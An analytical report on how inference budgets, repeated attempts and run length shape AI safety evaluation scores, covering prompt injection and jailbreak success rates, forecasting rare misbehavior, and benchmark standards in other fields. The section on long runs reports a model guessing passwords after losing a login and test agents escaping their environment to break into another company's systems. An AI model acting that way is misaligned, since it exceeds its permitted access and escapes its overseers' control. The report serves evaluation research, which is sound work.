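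### Brown's argument

In June 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that tests for dangerous capabilities are far too cheap. He said developers typically spend less than $100 per task, while a state could spend $10 million on an attack that mattered to it. That is more than 100,000 times as much. At the rate of improvement AISI found between 2 and 50 million tokens, a single tenfold increase in budget would raise the score by 18 percentage points.

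Developers cannot close this gap by spending more on tests. AISI's suite of 71 cyber tasks, with five runs per task, would cost $3.55 billion at $10 million per run. Brown therefore proposed that developers test at several affordable budgets, extrapolate the results to larger budgets and state how uncertain the extrapolation is. The abstract of a talk by Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, argues more generally that single scores hide trends that matter for safety, and calls for benchmarks and preparedness frameworks that account for realistic use with a lot of compute.

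Cerruti makes much the same proposal in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, starting from what an attacker can do. An attacker can write many variants of a prompt, use other models to improve them, and put more compute into whichever approach is working. (The next section covers the separate problems raised by repeated attempts against a model's safeguards.) Spending heavily on an attack is rational if the payoff is large enough. Cerruti still sees a use for fixed safety checks, but wants every safety claim labeled with the conditions under which it holds, including the attacker's level of effort.

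### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

Brown's main example is a dispute from February 2026, when Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses more inference compute per question. The new version scored 84.6% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*. On Humanity's Last Exam, the scores were 48.4% and 37.5%. Google released no safety results with the update, although Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* had covered an earlier version of the mode. Google had given safety testers access before subscribers when it first announced Deep Think for Gemini 3 in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*.

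Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, wrote that after such a jump in capability it would be "nuts" not to have produced a safety report. He added that companies have a bad incentive if only those that disclose risks face scrutiny. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the exchange in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. By his account, Google corrected its first statement and then said that the new version's added capability did not trigger its safety framework's requirements. It had run additional safety tests anyway and would publish them shortly. Mowshowitz found it unacceptable both to delay and to claim that testing was optional.

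Brown thought the critics were missing the point. He wrote that the release of Deep Think changed little, because anyone willing to build a harness that spent even more on inference could already get capabilities well beyond Deep Think's. In his view, the real problem was that developers and safety organisations still treated a model as having one level of capability, when on the hardest tests there was a massive difference between GPT-5.2 at low effort and at its highest effort. He suggested asking what a model could do with $1,000 of inference and a very good harness. If Google had answered that question for Gemini 3 Pro, Deep Think would probably have needed no separate safety assessment, since its main effect would have been to give casual users a good harness.

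Mowshowitz replied that if Google's harness was better than what an outsider could build, it needed its own tests. If it wasn't, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar harness before releasing the model, and other developers should do the same with theirs. He also objected that much of the work of scaling up inference is figuring out how to do it. Once a company sells a working method, a malicious user can pay $1,000 and get $1,000 worth of results without doing that work. This seems right to me, but it also supports Brown's remedy, because both men want the test to include the best harness available for purchase.

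The new Deep Think turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model that Google had not yet released, and not on Gemini 3 Pro, as both sides had assumed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, so 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the new Deep Think came with the new model and only 7.5 with the mode. This makes the episode a poor example of what inference compute can do. It also strengthens the critics' complaint, because subscribers were using a new model for which Google had published no safety results.

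Google DeepMind answered later that month in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which reported a full evaluation, run mostly in Deep Think mode. The model was below the alert thresholds in every area except cybersecurity. Earlier models had already passed the cyber alert threshold, so Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in that area with and without Deep Think. After accounting for inference costs, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think, and even at high levels of inference the results did not suggest greater capability.

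This seems to be evidence against Brown, since more compute didn't improve results in the area where AISI has found some of its clearest gains. But the card gives no token counts or dollar amounts, so readers can't tell how much compute "high levels" means. Deep Think is also only one way to use compute. It may help with a hard puzzle but do little for an agent that must work through a network for millions of tokens.

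OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-5. It did not repeat its safety evaluations for a setting that uses parallel inference compute, because it considered the results for the ordinary reasoning model a strong proxy. That may have been true, but only a test at that setting could confirm it.

### What the frameworks require

In his February posts, Brown wrote that most preparedness frameworks dated from around 2023, before inference scaling became effective. This was no longer true of OpenAI's framework. The company had replaced its first version, published in December 2023, in April 2025, seven months after announcing o1. The 2025 version was still "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company began to rewrite it in August.

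Google's framework has moved further toward Brown's position. In the April 2026 version, Google DeepMind commits to trying to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its evaluations, to assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. It also acknowledges that others may put much more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than it puts into assessing them, so evaluations should be conservative. (It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does.) These points are close to Brown's premises. But the commitment doesn't specify a budget, and "appropriate" could mean $100 or $100,000.

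The Deep Think dispute exposes a gap in the same framework. After a model's first release, Google DeepMind checks for a material change in capability when a round of post-training ends, and uses the result to decide whether the later version needs a new assessment. But a new inference mode, a price cut, or a better harness from another company can let users get more out of an existing model without any further training, and so without triggering the check.

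Some newer proposals leave out inference compute. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a common limit to capability until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggests is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next token of a text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's capability without changing the perplexity measured at that stage. Extra inference compute has the same effect, so a model could stay under the limit while its capability in use kept rising. Pachocki's essay recommends combining several measures, and a score obtained with a large inference budget would be a natural addition.

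### The Last Ones

The best evidence that tests with small budgets miss dangerous capabilities comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In a March 2026 study, AISI ran seven models on such ranges with budgets from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance was up to 59% higher with the largest budget than with the smallest, an increase that would turn a score of 10 into about 16. An attacker could get this improvement without any special skill by raising the token limit.

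AISI estimates that The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Later models completed it, but none of the models AISI tested could do so with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would therefore have given every model a completion rate of zero.

Testers can reduce this problem by giving credit for progress through the attack. A model that gets halfway with 10 million tokens is a better candidate for a large-budget run than one that fails at the first step. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and uses very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as compute increases. That would give testers a rule for when to stop, though growth could also pause because of a limit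 in the harness.

### Does projection work?

Brown's proposal depends on estimating results at budgets that nobody has tried. AISI lists this as an open question and is working on methods. Results from earlier sections allow a few rough checks.

Projecting from smaller budgets works well on FrontierML. A straight line through Claude Opus 5.5's scores at $10 and $50, with budget on a logarithmic axis, gives 58.4 at $200, and the actual score was 58.8. In METR's rerun of Claude Opus 4.5, projection would have overestimated the gain, because the curve still seemed to be rising at the old cap but four times the budget added almost nothing. On The Last Ones, projection would have underestimated the result, because there were no completions at 10 or 20 million tokens and the prediction for larger budgets would have been zero.

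The FrontierML and METR checks each cover only a fourfold increase in budget. Brown's gap between $100 and $10 million is a 100,000-fold increase, and a prediction over that range depends heavily on the choice of curve. In AISI's illustration, a straight line fits the two points exactly, but so do an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, steepens and levels off near 100%, and a curve that stops rising at 50 million tokens.

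| Budget (tokens) | Straight line | S-shaped curve | Plateau at 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 million | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 500 million | 48% | 66% | 30% |
| 5 billion | 66% | 90% | 30% |

On the S-shaped curve here, the log-odds of success rise by 1.5 with every tenfold increase in tokens. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate.

More runs at the same two budgets would not settle whether the straight line or the S-shaped curve is right. With five runs on each of 71 tasks, and treating all runs as independent, chance alone gives the straight-line projection at 5 billion tokens a standard error of about 6 points. Switching between the two curves changes the projection by 24 points, so an error bar that reflects only chance would be much too small. Measuring at a third budget helps more than extra runs, especially if that budget is well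 above the other two. The tester can also leave the third result out of the fit and check whether the projection from the smaller budgets predicts it.

### Budgets beyond those used in training

A projection can also fail because of how the developer trained the model. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), a Forethought essay, distinguishes two cases. Suppose a model never used more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning on a task during training. In the first case, its results stop improving at about 100,000 tokens. Tillman believes early reasoning models such as o1 were like this. In the second case, results keep improving at a million or a billion tokens. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation and thinks developers began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains.

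To measure it, Tillman takes N as the per-task compute below which 99% of all training compute was spent. He chose this over the maximum because one enormous training task would raise the maximum without teaching the model much. Two numbers then describe what happens above N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope p compares the actual gains with those predicted by f, a curve fitted to results below N:

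performance at C = f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)]

Here C is a budget larger than N. If p is 1, the model gains as much as the fitted curve predicts, and if p is 0.5, it gains half as much. For example, suppose a model scores 10% with 1 million tokens and 30% with 10 million, and N is 10 million tokens.

| Behaviour above N | Score at 100 million tokens | Score at 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1, no ceiling | 50% | 70% |
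| p = 0.5, no ceiling | 40% | 50% |
| p = 1, ceiling of 10 × N | 50% | 50% |
| No extrapolation | 30% | 30% |

A tester who measured this model only up to 10 million tokens would see the same curve in all four cases. A straight-line projection to a billion tokens would be right in the first case and 20 to 40 points too high in the other three.

A projection can also be too low. Tillman expects better context management and multi-agent systems to improve the ceiling and slope. If someone builds such a system after the test, the same model could do better than projected from the old harness, even if its results with that harness had levelled off.

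Outside testers are at a further disadvantage because they don't know how much compute a developer used per task in training. They can't tell whether their budgets are below N, where a good fit is expected, or above it, where the result is evidence about extrapolation. Developers know N and could easily disclose it with their safety results.

### How much would an attacker spend?

Brown's $10 million suits a state with an important target, but it would be a strange budget for judging what a petty criminal could do. A tester could instead work from the value of the attack. Suppose that success is worth V dollars to the attacker and that each tenfold increase in spending raises the chance of success by b. The attacker's expected profit is then highest at a spending of

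C = b · V / ln 10

This is the same calculation as METR's expenditure-adjusted score. With the slope in AISI's illustration, b is about 0.18, so the attacker should spend about 8% of the value of success. For a payoff of $100,000, that is roughly $7,800, or nearly 800 times what AISI paid for an average run at its 50-million-token limit. The formula assumes that the straight line continues, and it stops working once success is nearly certain. It also ignores the chance of being caught, and a state may have motives that can't be valued in money. Still, it shows that an attacker without state backing could realistically spend far more than is spent on today's tests.

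How much danger AI adds at a given budget depends partly on what an attacker could do by spending the same money on people. With $10 million, a state could hire 50 specialists for a year at $200,000 each. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* bases its cyber risk assessment on this kind of comparison, estimating what each step of a serious attack costs and how far AI could reduce that cost. On this approach, an attack that takes $10 million of inference may add little to the danger if a human team could carry it out for less. This is also why Google DeepMind adjusted the Deep Think results for inference costs. The approach is less persuasive where skilled people are scarce or unwilling to take part, since a model can then make possible an attack that the attacker could not have hired people to carry out.

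An attacker also could not practically spend so much money on one agent. The longest MirrorCode run mentioned earlier lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. At that rate, one agent would need about 200 years to spend $10 million. The attacker would have to run thousands of agents at once, and the scaling curve of a single agent is a poor guide to what they would achieve together.

Diminishing returns weaken the case for very large test budgets. On the logarithmic curves that Forethought describes, going from $10 to $100 raises the score as much as going from $1 million to $10 million, so a tester can get most of the information at low cost. AISI suggests choosing the budget at which cost per success is lowest. That budget is a good estimate of what an attack would cost an efficient attacker. But it can be too small to show whether the model can carry out the attack at all, because some tasks may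 yield their first success only at a much higher budget.

Time can limit a test as much as money does. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers sometimes get days with a model instead of the weeks they once had. They often share a single connection with a usage limit, so they can't finish a large evaluation before release even if they can pay for it. For them, a few long runs on the hardest tasks would probably be more informative than many short runs on the whole suite.

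Falling prices are a reason to use a larger budget than today's attackers would. At MIRI's median estimate of a 73-fold fall per year, a result that costs $10 million today would cost $1,000 in a little over two years. However, much of that decline comes from newer models, which will have their own safety tests. For a model that is already released, the relevant price is that of running the same model, which can also fall quickly. NVIDIA claims that the cost of running gpt-oss-120b fell fivefold in two months. The developer of a closed model can repeat its tests as prices fall and restrict access if the conclusion changes. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them, so its tests need to cover the budgets that attackers will be able to afford for as long as the model is worth using.

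## How do attempts and run length change a safety score?

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on one security test. The rate rose to 33.6% when the attacker had ten attempts and to 63% with a hundred. A reader who saw only one of these figures could think the model was fairly safe or badly exposed, depending on the number of attempts.

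Tests of safeguards and conduct measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, resists manipulation or misbehaves unprompted. These rates depend on how many tries the attacker gets, how much the model reasons before it acts, and how long each run lasts.

### From one attempt to a hundred

By the formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − p)^k, a 1% chance per try becomes 63% over 100 independent tries.

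That calculation assumes that all prompts are equally risky. Suppose instead that 1% of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do. The one-try rate is again 1%, but it stays at 1% after a hundred tries because repeating a prompt never changes its result.

Most tests fall between these cases. If prompt i has its own chance p_i, the rate at k tries is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all prompts. A one-try rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any 100-try rate from 1% to 63%, and only the spread of risk across prompts can narrow the range. (An attacker who learns from failed tries may exceed 63%.)

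The way failures are spread across prompts can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose one model always complies with 5% of harmful prompts and never with the others, while a second complies with every prompt 1% of the time. With one try per prompt, the second model looks safer, at 1% against 5%. From the sixth try onward it looks worse, and after a hundred tries it has complied at least once with 63% of the prompts, while the first model is still at 5%.

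The table shows how far real tests are from the equal-risk case by comparing the formula's predictions, based on published one-try rates, with measured results. The rates are for prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that an agent reads. The Opus 4.6 figures come from the technology news site VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.

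| Model | One-try rate | Tries | Predicted if risk is equal | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (computer use) | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula always overestimates, especially when there are many tries, because the easy cases succeed in the early tries and the remaining ones are harder than average.

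The Opus 5 system card reports an extreme case. In a test of computer use, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about nine of them. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. A developer would respond differently to one weak spot than to a slight weakness everywhere, and the overall success rate alone doesn't distinguish between them.

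Refusal rates have the same ambiguity. In a test of malicious coding requests, Anthropic ran each prompt ten times, and Opus 5 refused 89% of the time. The other 11% could come from a few requests that it always accepts or from many that it sometimes accepts.

### When can two attack success rates be compared?

Researchers often report an "attack success rate" without saying how many tries it covers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the figure is usually the share of harmful goals an attacker achieved rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. A researcher can therefore raise it just by allowing more tries per goal.

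One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an established one. It drew 392 responses per request for the new method and counted a success if any of them was harmful, but drew only one response per request for the established method. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 draws would produce at least one harmful response 98% of the time. The 58-point gap may reflect a better method, more tries or both, and readers can't tell which from the published figures.

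Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no special attack method. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was graded harmful. An earlier study of the same requests had reported 31% with a single try, and 88% for the best of 17 specialised methods with about 50 tries. The two teams used different graders, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but most of the specialised method's reported advantage could have come from repeated tries. Chouldechova's team also varied the sampling settings of two Llama 2 models. The one-try rate stayed near 20% at most settings, but the rate over 49 tries varied widely because some settings spread the same average risk over more requests.

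They set two conditions for comparing rates. Under conceptual coherence, the two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which rules out 392 tries against one. Under measurement validity, each rate must be an accurate estimate of its quantity, and here the grader matters most. If a fraction α of responses is truly harmful, the expected one-try rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the grader catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Suppose that half of two models' responses are harmful and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for one model, the measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the other, the rate is 46%. The models are equally safe, and a 14-point difference comes entirely from the grader.

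The more tries each request gets, the more likely it is that a grading error will be counted as a successful attack. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one response in 100 tries for 63% of requests, even if the model never complied. When an attack success rate over many tries is high, someone therefore needs to check the flagged responses by hand.

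Poorly chosen requests can also make a safety score misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten political requests in one published test of compliance with usage policies. They found only one where answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, so a high success rate on the other nine shows little about safety.

Some comparisons in the Opus 5 card also remain uncertain even when the number of tries is the same. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested competitors through their public services, which may have had some. In the coding test, the attacker learned from an earlier set of models before it attacked the latest ones. If that set included Opus 4.8 but not Opus 5, part of Opus 5's improvement may be due to the attacker being less suited to attacking it.

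Two safety scores can sometimes be compared even when the number of attempts differs. The success rate was 3.1% for one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for fifteen attempts against Opus 5. Extra attempts cannot lower the success rate, so the unequal budget put Opus 5 at a disadvantage, and its rate was still lower.

Readers seldom have enough data even to reason this way. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents from spring 2026. Anthropic gave prompt injection rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 on others. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta did not report how rates changed with more attempts.

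### Predicting the rate at a thousand attempts

Running every request a thousand times is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the result from a smaller number of tries. They assume that the per-try chances across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. They fit both parameters to the number of successes per request. If R(n) is the success rate at n tries, the rate at a larger number N is then approximately

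R(N) = 1 − (1 − R(n)) · (n/N)^α

For example, let the rate be 60% at 100 tries and α be 0.3. Each tenfold increase in tries then halves the share of requests still holding out, so the rate is about 80% at 1,000 tries and 90% at 10,000. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero, and the rate climbs slowly. (One passage of the paper has this backwards, but the formula is unambiguous.)

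The researchers tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two graders. Their predictions of the 1,000-try rate from 100 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and 6 at worst. The obvious alternative, estimating each request's chance of success p from its own 100 tries and calculating 1 − (1 − p)^k for k = 1,000 tries, was off by 12.04 points on average because it sets p to zero for any request with no success in 100 tries.

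In the same experiments, one attack method did worse than another against GPT-4.1-mini on a single try, overtook it by the fifteenth, and led by 93% to 75% after a thousand tries. A defender who used single-try results to choose which weakness to fix would have chosen the one that was less dangerous over many tries.

The method is inherently pessimistic because its formula approaches 100% as attempts increase for any positive α, so it can't represent a safeguard that never fails on certain requests. Feng and colleagues tested only two rather small and old models, and the fitted parameters apply only to the requests used to fit them. Within those limits, a tenfold extrapolation with an error of a few points is far better than guessing from a one-try rate.

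### The defender's reasoning budget

The model under attack also has a compute budget, and OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) made the first broad case that a larger one helps it resist attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, they varied both the attacker's resources and the amount of reasoning done by o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models. On many tasks, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer, although nobody had trained the models against those attacks.

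Longer reasoning helped the model resist attacks most clearly when the rules were unambiguous, as when an outsider's text tried to make it give a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. It helped much less with requests that might or might not break a safety policy, because the attacker could often find a wording that the policy did not clearly forbid, and more reasoning doesn't resolve that ambiguity. In some cases, a little more reasoning helped the attacker at first, perhaps because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instruction at all.

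*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open-weight models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored injected instructions about 35% of the time at the smallest budget and 75% at the largest. It protected a secret contained in its instructions about 60% of the time at the smallest budget and 80% at the largest. Larger budgets barely changed how the models handled plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

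The result reverses if the test counts what the model writes while reasoning. Some systems show that text to the user, and a secret that appears there has leaked even if the final answer omits it. By this measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its budget grew. Wu and colleagues explain this with the same formula as before: if each token has a small chance q of being harmful, the chance that at least one of L tokens is harmful is 1 − (1 − q)^L, which grows with L. How much this matters depends on the attack, since an injected instruction that the model repeats in its reasoning and then ignores may do no damage.

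Newer models don't follow a simple rule. The Opus 5 system card gives the share of successful injection attempts with the model's extended reasoning on and off, without extra safeguards:

| Model and setting | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browser | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, computer use | 2.25% | 6.04% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.41% |
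| Claude Opus 5, web browser | 3.70% | 4.30% |

Reasoning cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 by more than half in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. The browser result is unlikely to be chance, since attacks succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios with reasoning and 60 without. A tester comparing two models' resistance should therefore fix the reasoning setting as well as the number of attempts, and should not assume that more reasoning makes a model safer.

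### Forecasting rare conduct

Some misconduct is too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. If a tester sees no case in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A thousand trials with no misconduct are compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million uses.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring how likely each query was to cause the behaviour. A query that produced a safe answer may still have had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful one. For some behaviours, a tester can read this chance directly from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, but for others the tester has to sample many answers.

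Let Q(n) be the chance of an unsafe response to the riskiest query in n. The researchers found that −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law in n, so it shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a chance of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴, then −log₁₀ Q(n) has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases take it to 2.7 and then 1.8, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should have a chance of about 1.7%. To make the forecast, the tester fits the power law to the ten riskiest queries in the small test and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

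Many small risks can also add up without any query standing out. The chance of at least one case among n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

which is the formula for repeated attempts with a different p for each query. In some of the experiments this total was high even though no single query was likely to cause harm.

Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to make rough forecasts of how risky the riskiest query would be in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases, but a few large misses brought the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler statistical method had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

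The experiments used Claude 3 and 3.5 models, covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and drew test and deployment queries from the same source. Real attackers change their queries in response to the model, and ordinary users find new uses for it, so a forecast based on past queries may miss later failures.

### Misconduct that appears only in long runs

A longer run gives an agent more chances to misbehave. If the chance of misbehavior is 0.01% at each step, the chance that the agent misbehaves at least once is 0.5% in a 50-step run and 39% in a 5,000-step run.

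Testers can reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they count misbehavior per run or per step. Suppose one agent misbehaves in 2% of its 200-step runs and another in 10% of its 2,000-step runs. The second misbehaves five times as often per run but only about half as often per step. If both agents were doing the same job, the rate per run is more useful to the customer, because the extra steps are part of how the second agent works. If the second agent had a job ten times as long, the rate per step is the fairer comparison.

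If misconduct simply accumulates over a run, a tester could predict the long-run rate from short runs. But some misconduct arises only in situations that short runs never reach. An agent has no reason to look for a way around a restriction until it has met the restriction and used up the permitted options. Anthropic reports that an early version of Opus 5 guessed passwords after accidentally losing its login to a service, a situation few short tests would have included. OpenAI reports that in July 2026, agents in a test of hacking ability used a substantial amount of inference compute to get out of their test environment and then broke into another company's systems. A low token cap can end a run before such behavior becomes possible. The measured rate is then zero, and neither the formula for repeated attempts nor a forecast from short runs would reveal the problem.

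Testers can start a run midway, with a record of earlier work and an obstacle in place, to see how the agent responds using less compute than a full-length run. This doesn't show how often the agent would reach that situation by itself, so testers still need some full-length runs to estimate how often the behavior would occur.

### Do larger models get better safety scores anyway?

Models given equal attempts and equal reasoning can still differ in training. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything separate from general ability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the scores from a dozen capability benchmarks into one capability score. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

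In the study, many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. MT-Bench, which grades conversations and which the study treated as a test of alignment with human preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.79 with capability and 0.80 with training compute. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, both correlations were about 0.62. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so these two tests tracked general capability about as closely as another capability test would. This creates a risk that a developer could train a larger model and present its higher score as progress in safety.

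Resistance to attack was an exception. Zaremba and colleagues cite the same study as finding that models pre-trained with more compute tended to be less resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They also cite other work from 2024 in which larger models were modestly but not reliably more resistant on most tasks. They themselves showed that more inference compute could improve resistance where more training compute had done little.

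In the 2026 figures, more capable models weren't consistently more or less resistant either. Among the three GPT-5.6 variants in the Opus 5 card, the most capable, Sol, was also the most resistant: attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, against 30.4% and 43.9% for the other two. Claude Mythos 5 outscored Sonnet 5 in the card's influence-campaign capability test and also did better in the 15-attempt injection test, where attack success was 2.6% against 5.9%. But in the browser test with reasoning on, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. These are single comparisons between differently trained models, so they can't replace a study of dozens of models, but they make it hard to predict a model's resistance from its size.

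How to interpret a safety comparison between models trained with different amounts of compute depends on the benchmark. Suppose that scores on a safety benchmark rise by 5 points, on average, with every tenfold increase in training compute. If a new model has ten times the training compute of an older one and scores 5 points higher, the gain is not evidence of better safety work. To provide that evidence, the new model would have to score above the trend or above other models of similar capability. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability, which would let readers adjust for capability. Someone choosing which of the two models to use doesn't need this adjustment, because a lower rate of harm is valuable whether it came from safety work or from scale.

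## How do other fields compare products on equal terms?

Other fields mostly compare products on equal terms by standardizing the test conditions. Where one set of conditions would not suit everyone, some standards bodies publish two scores, one under strict rules and one under looser ones. Others print a price or an energy figure beside the score. Manufacturers have found ways around many of these rules, and the later revisions are as useful to know about as the original rules.

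Most of these tests fix the quality of the work and measure something else, such as time, fuel or power. For example, every car drives the same simulated journey, and the tester measures how much fuel it uses. AI testers usually fix the resources and measure the quality instead, as chess testers do.

### One amplifier with two ratings

An amplifier puts out more power if the tester drives it until the sound distorts, or connects it to a speaker with lower electrical resistance. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (2024) gives examples of both. One amplifier might deliver 20 watts at 0.5% distortion and 30 watts at 5%. Another might deliver 215 watts into an 8-ohm speaker, 350 watts into a 4-ohm speaker and 550 watts into a 2-ohm speaker.

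Suppose a shop sells one amplifier as a 30-watt model, next to a rival that its maker rated at 25 watts with 0.5% distortion. At 0.5% distortion, the first amplifier delivers only 20 watts, so it is 5 watts weaker than the rival, even though the advertised figures make it look 5 watts more powerful.

Before the FTC regulated amplifier power claims in 1974, makers advertised "music power". To estimate an amplifier's output at home, buyers had to subtract 10% to 25% and then halve the result, so a 100-watt claim meant about 38 to 45 watts. The 1974 rule fixed some of the test conditions. For example, the air had to be at least 25°C, which stopped makers from using cooling equipment to reach outputs that would overheat the amplifier in a living room. But sellers still had some choice of load and could choose any frequency range and distortion level, as long as they disclosed what they had used.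 In 2000 the FTC dropped this disclosure requirement for media advertisements but kept it for brochures and specification sheets.

The FTC began to review the rule in December 2020. Its staff found dozens of cases in which sellers advertised the same equipment with very different wattages, and specification sheets showed that the makers had tested under different conditions. The FTC concluded that disclosing test conditions was unlikely to prevent deception, because ordinary buyers can't convert ratings from one set of conditions to another. In 2024 it standardized all three conditions: a load of 8 ohms, the full range of human hearing from 20 Hz to 20 kHz, and no more than 1% distortion and noise. A rating measured under these conditions is labeled "FTC Power Output Rating", and sellers who quote another figure must make clear that it isn't an FTC rating. Sellers still do the testing themselves,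 and the FTC can act against false claims afterwards.

Choosing the fixed values was difficult. The FTC first proposed a distortion limit of 0.1%, but a commenter pointed out that none of the vacuum-tube amplifiers reviewed by the magazine *Stereophile* in ten years could have met it, so they would have had no legal rating. A very small token limit causes a similar problem for models that reason at length. Qwen 3 32B, for example, often ran out of tokens before it answered.

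The industry resisted the new rule. In its comments, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a trade group, proposed letting each manufacturer choose the load and the frequency range, which would have restored most of the freedom that caused the problem. It later petitioned for the rule to apply only to newly designed products, according to an FTC notice (2024). The trade site Audioholics (2024) urged readers to ask for the whole rule to be reopened. The FTC lists the rule among its current rulemakings for 2026, so the test conditions may change again.

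### Base and peak scores for processors

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is an industry body that writes computer benchmarks. Its SPEC CPU 2026 benchmark has 52 programs in four suites, and a computer scores higher the faster it runs them. The tester first uses a compiler to turn each program's source code into instructions for the processor. Compilers have many settings, called flags, and well-chosen flags can make a program run noticeably faster on the same computer.

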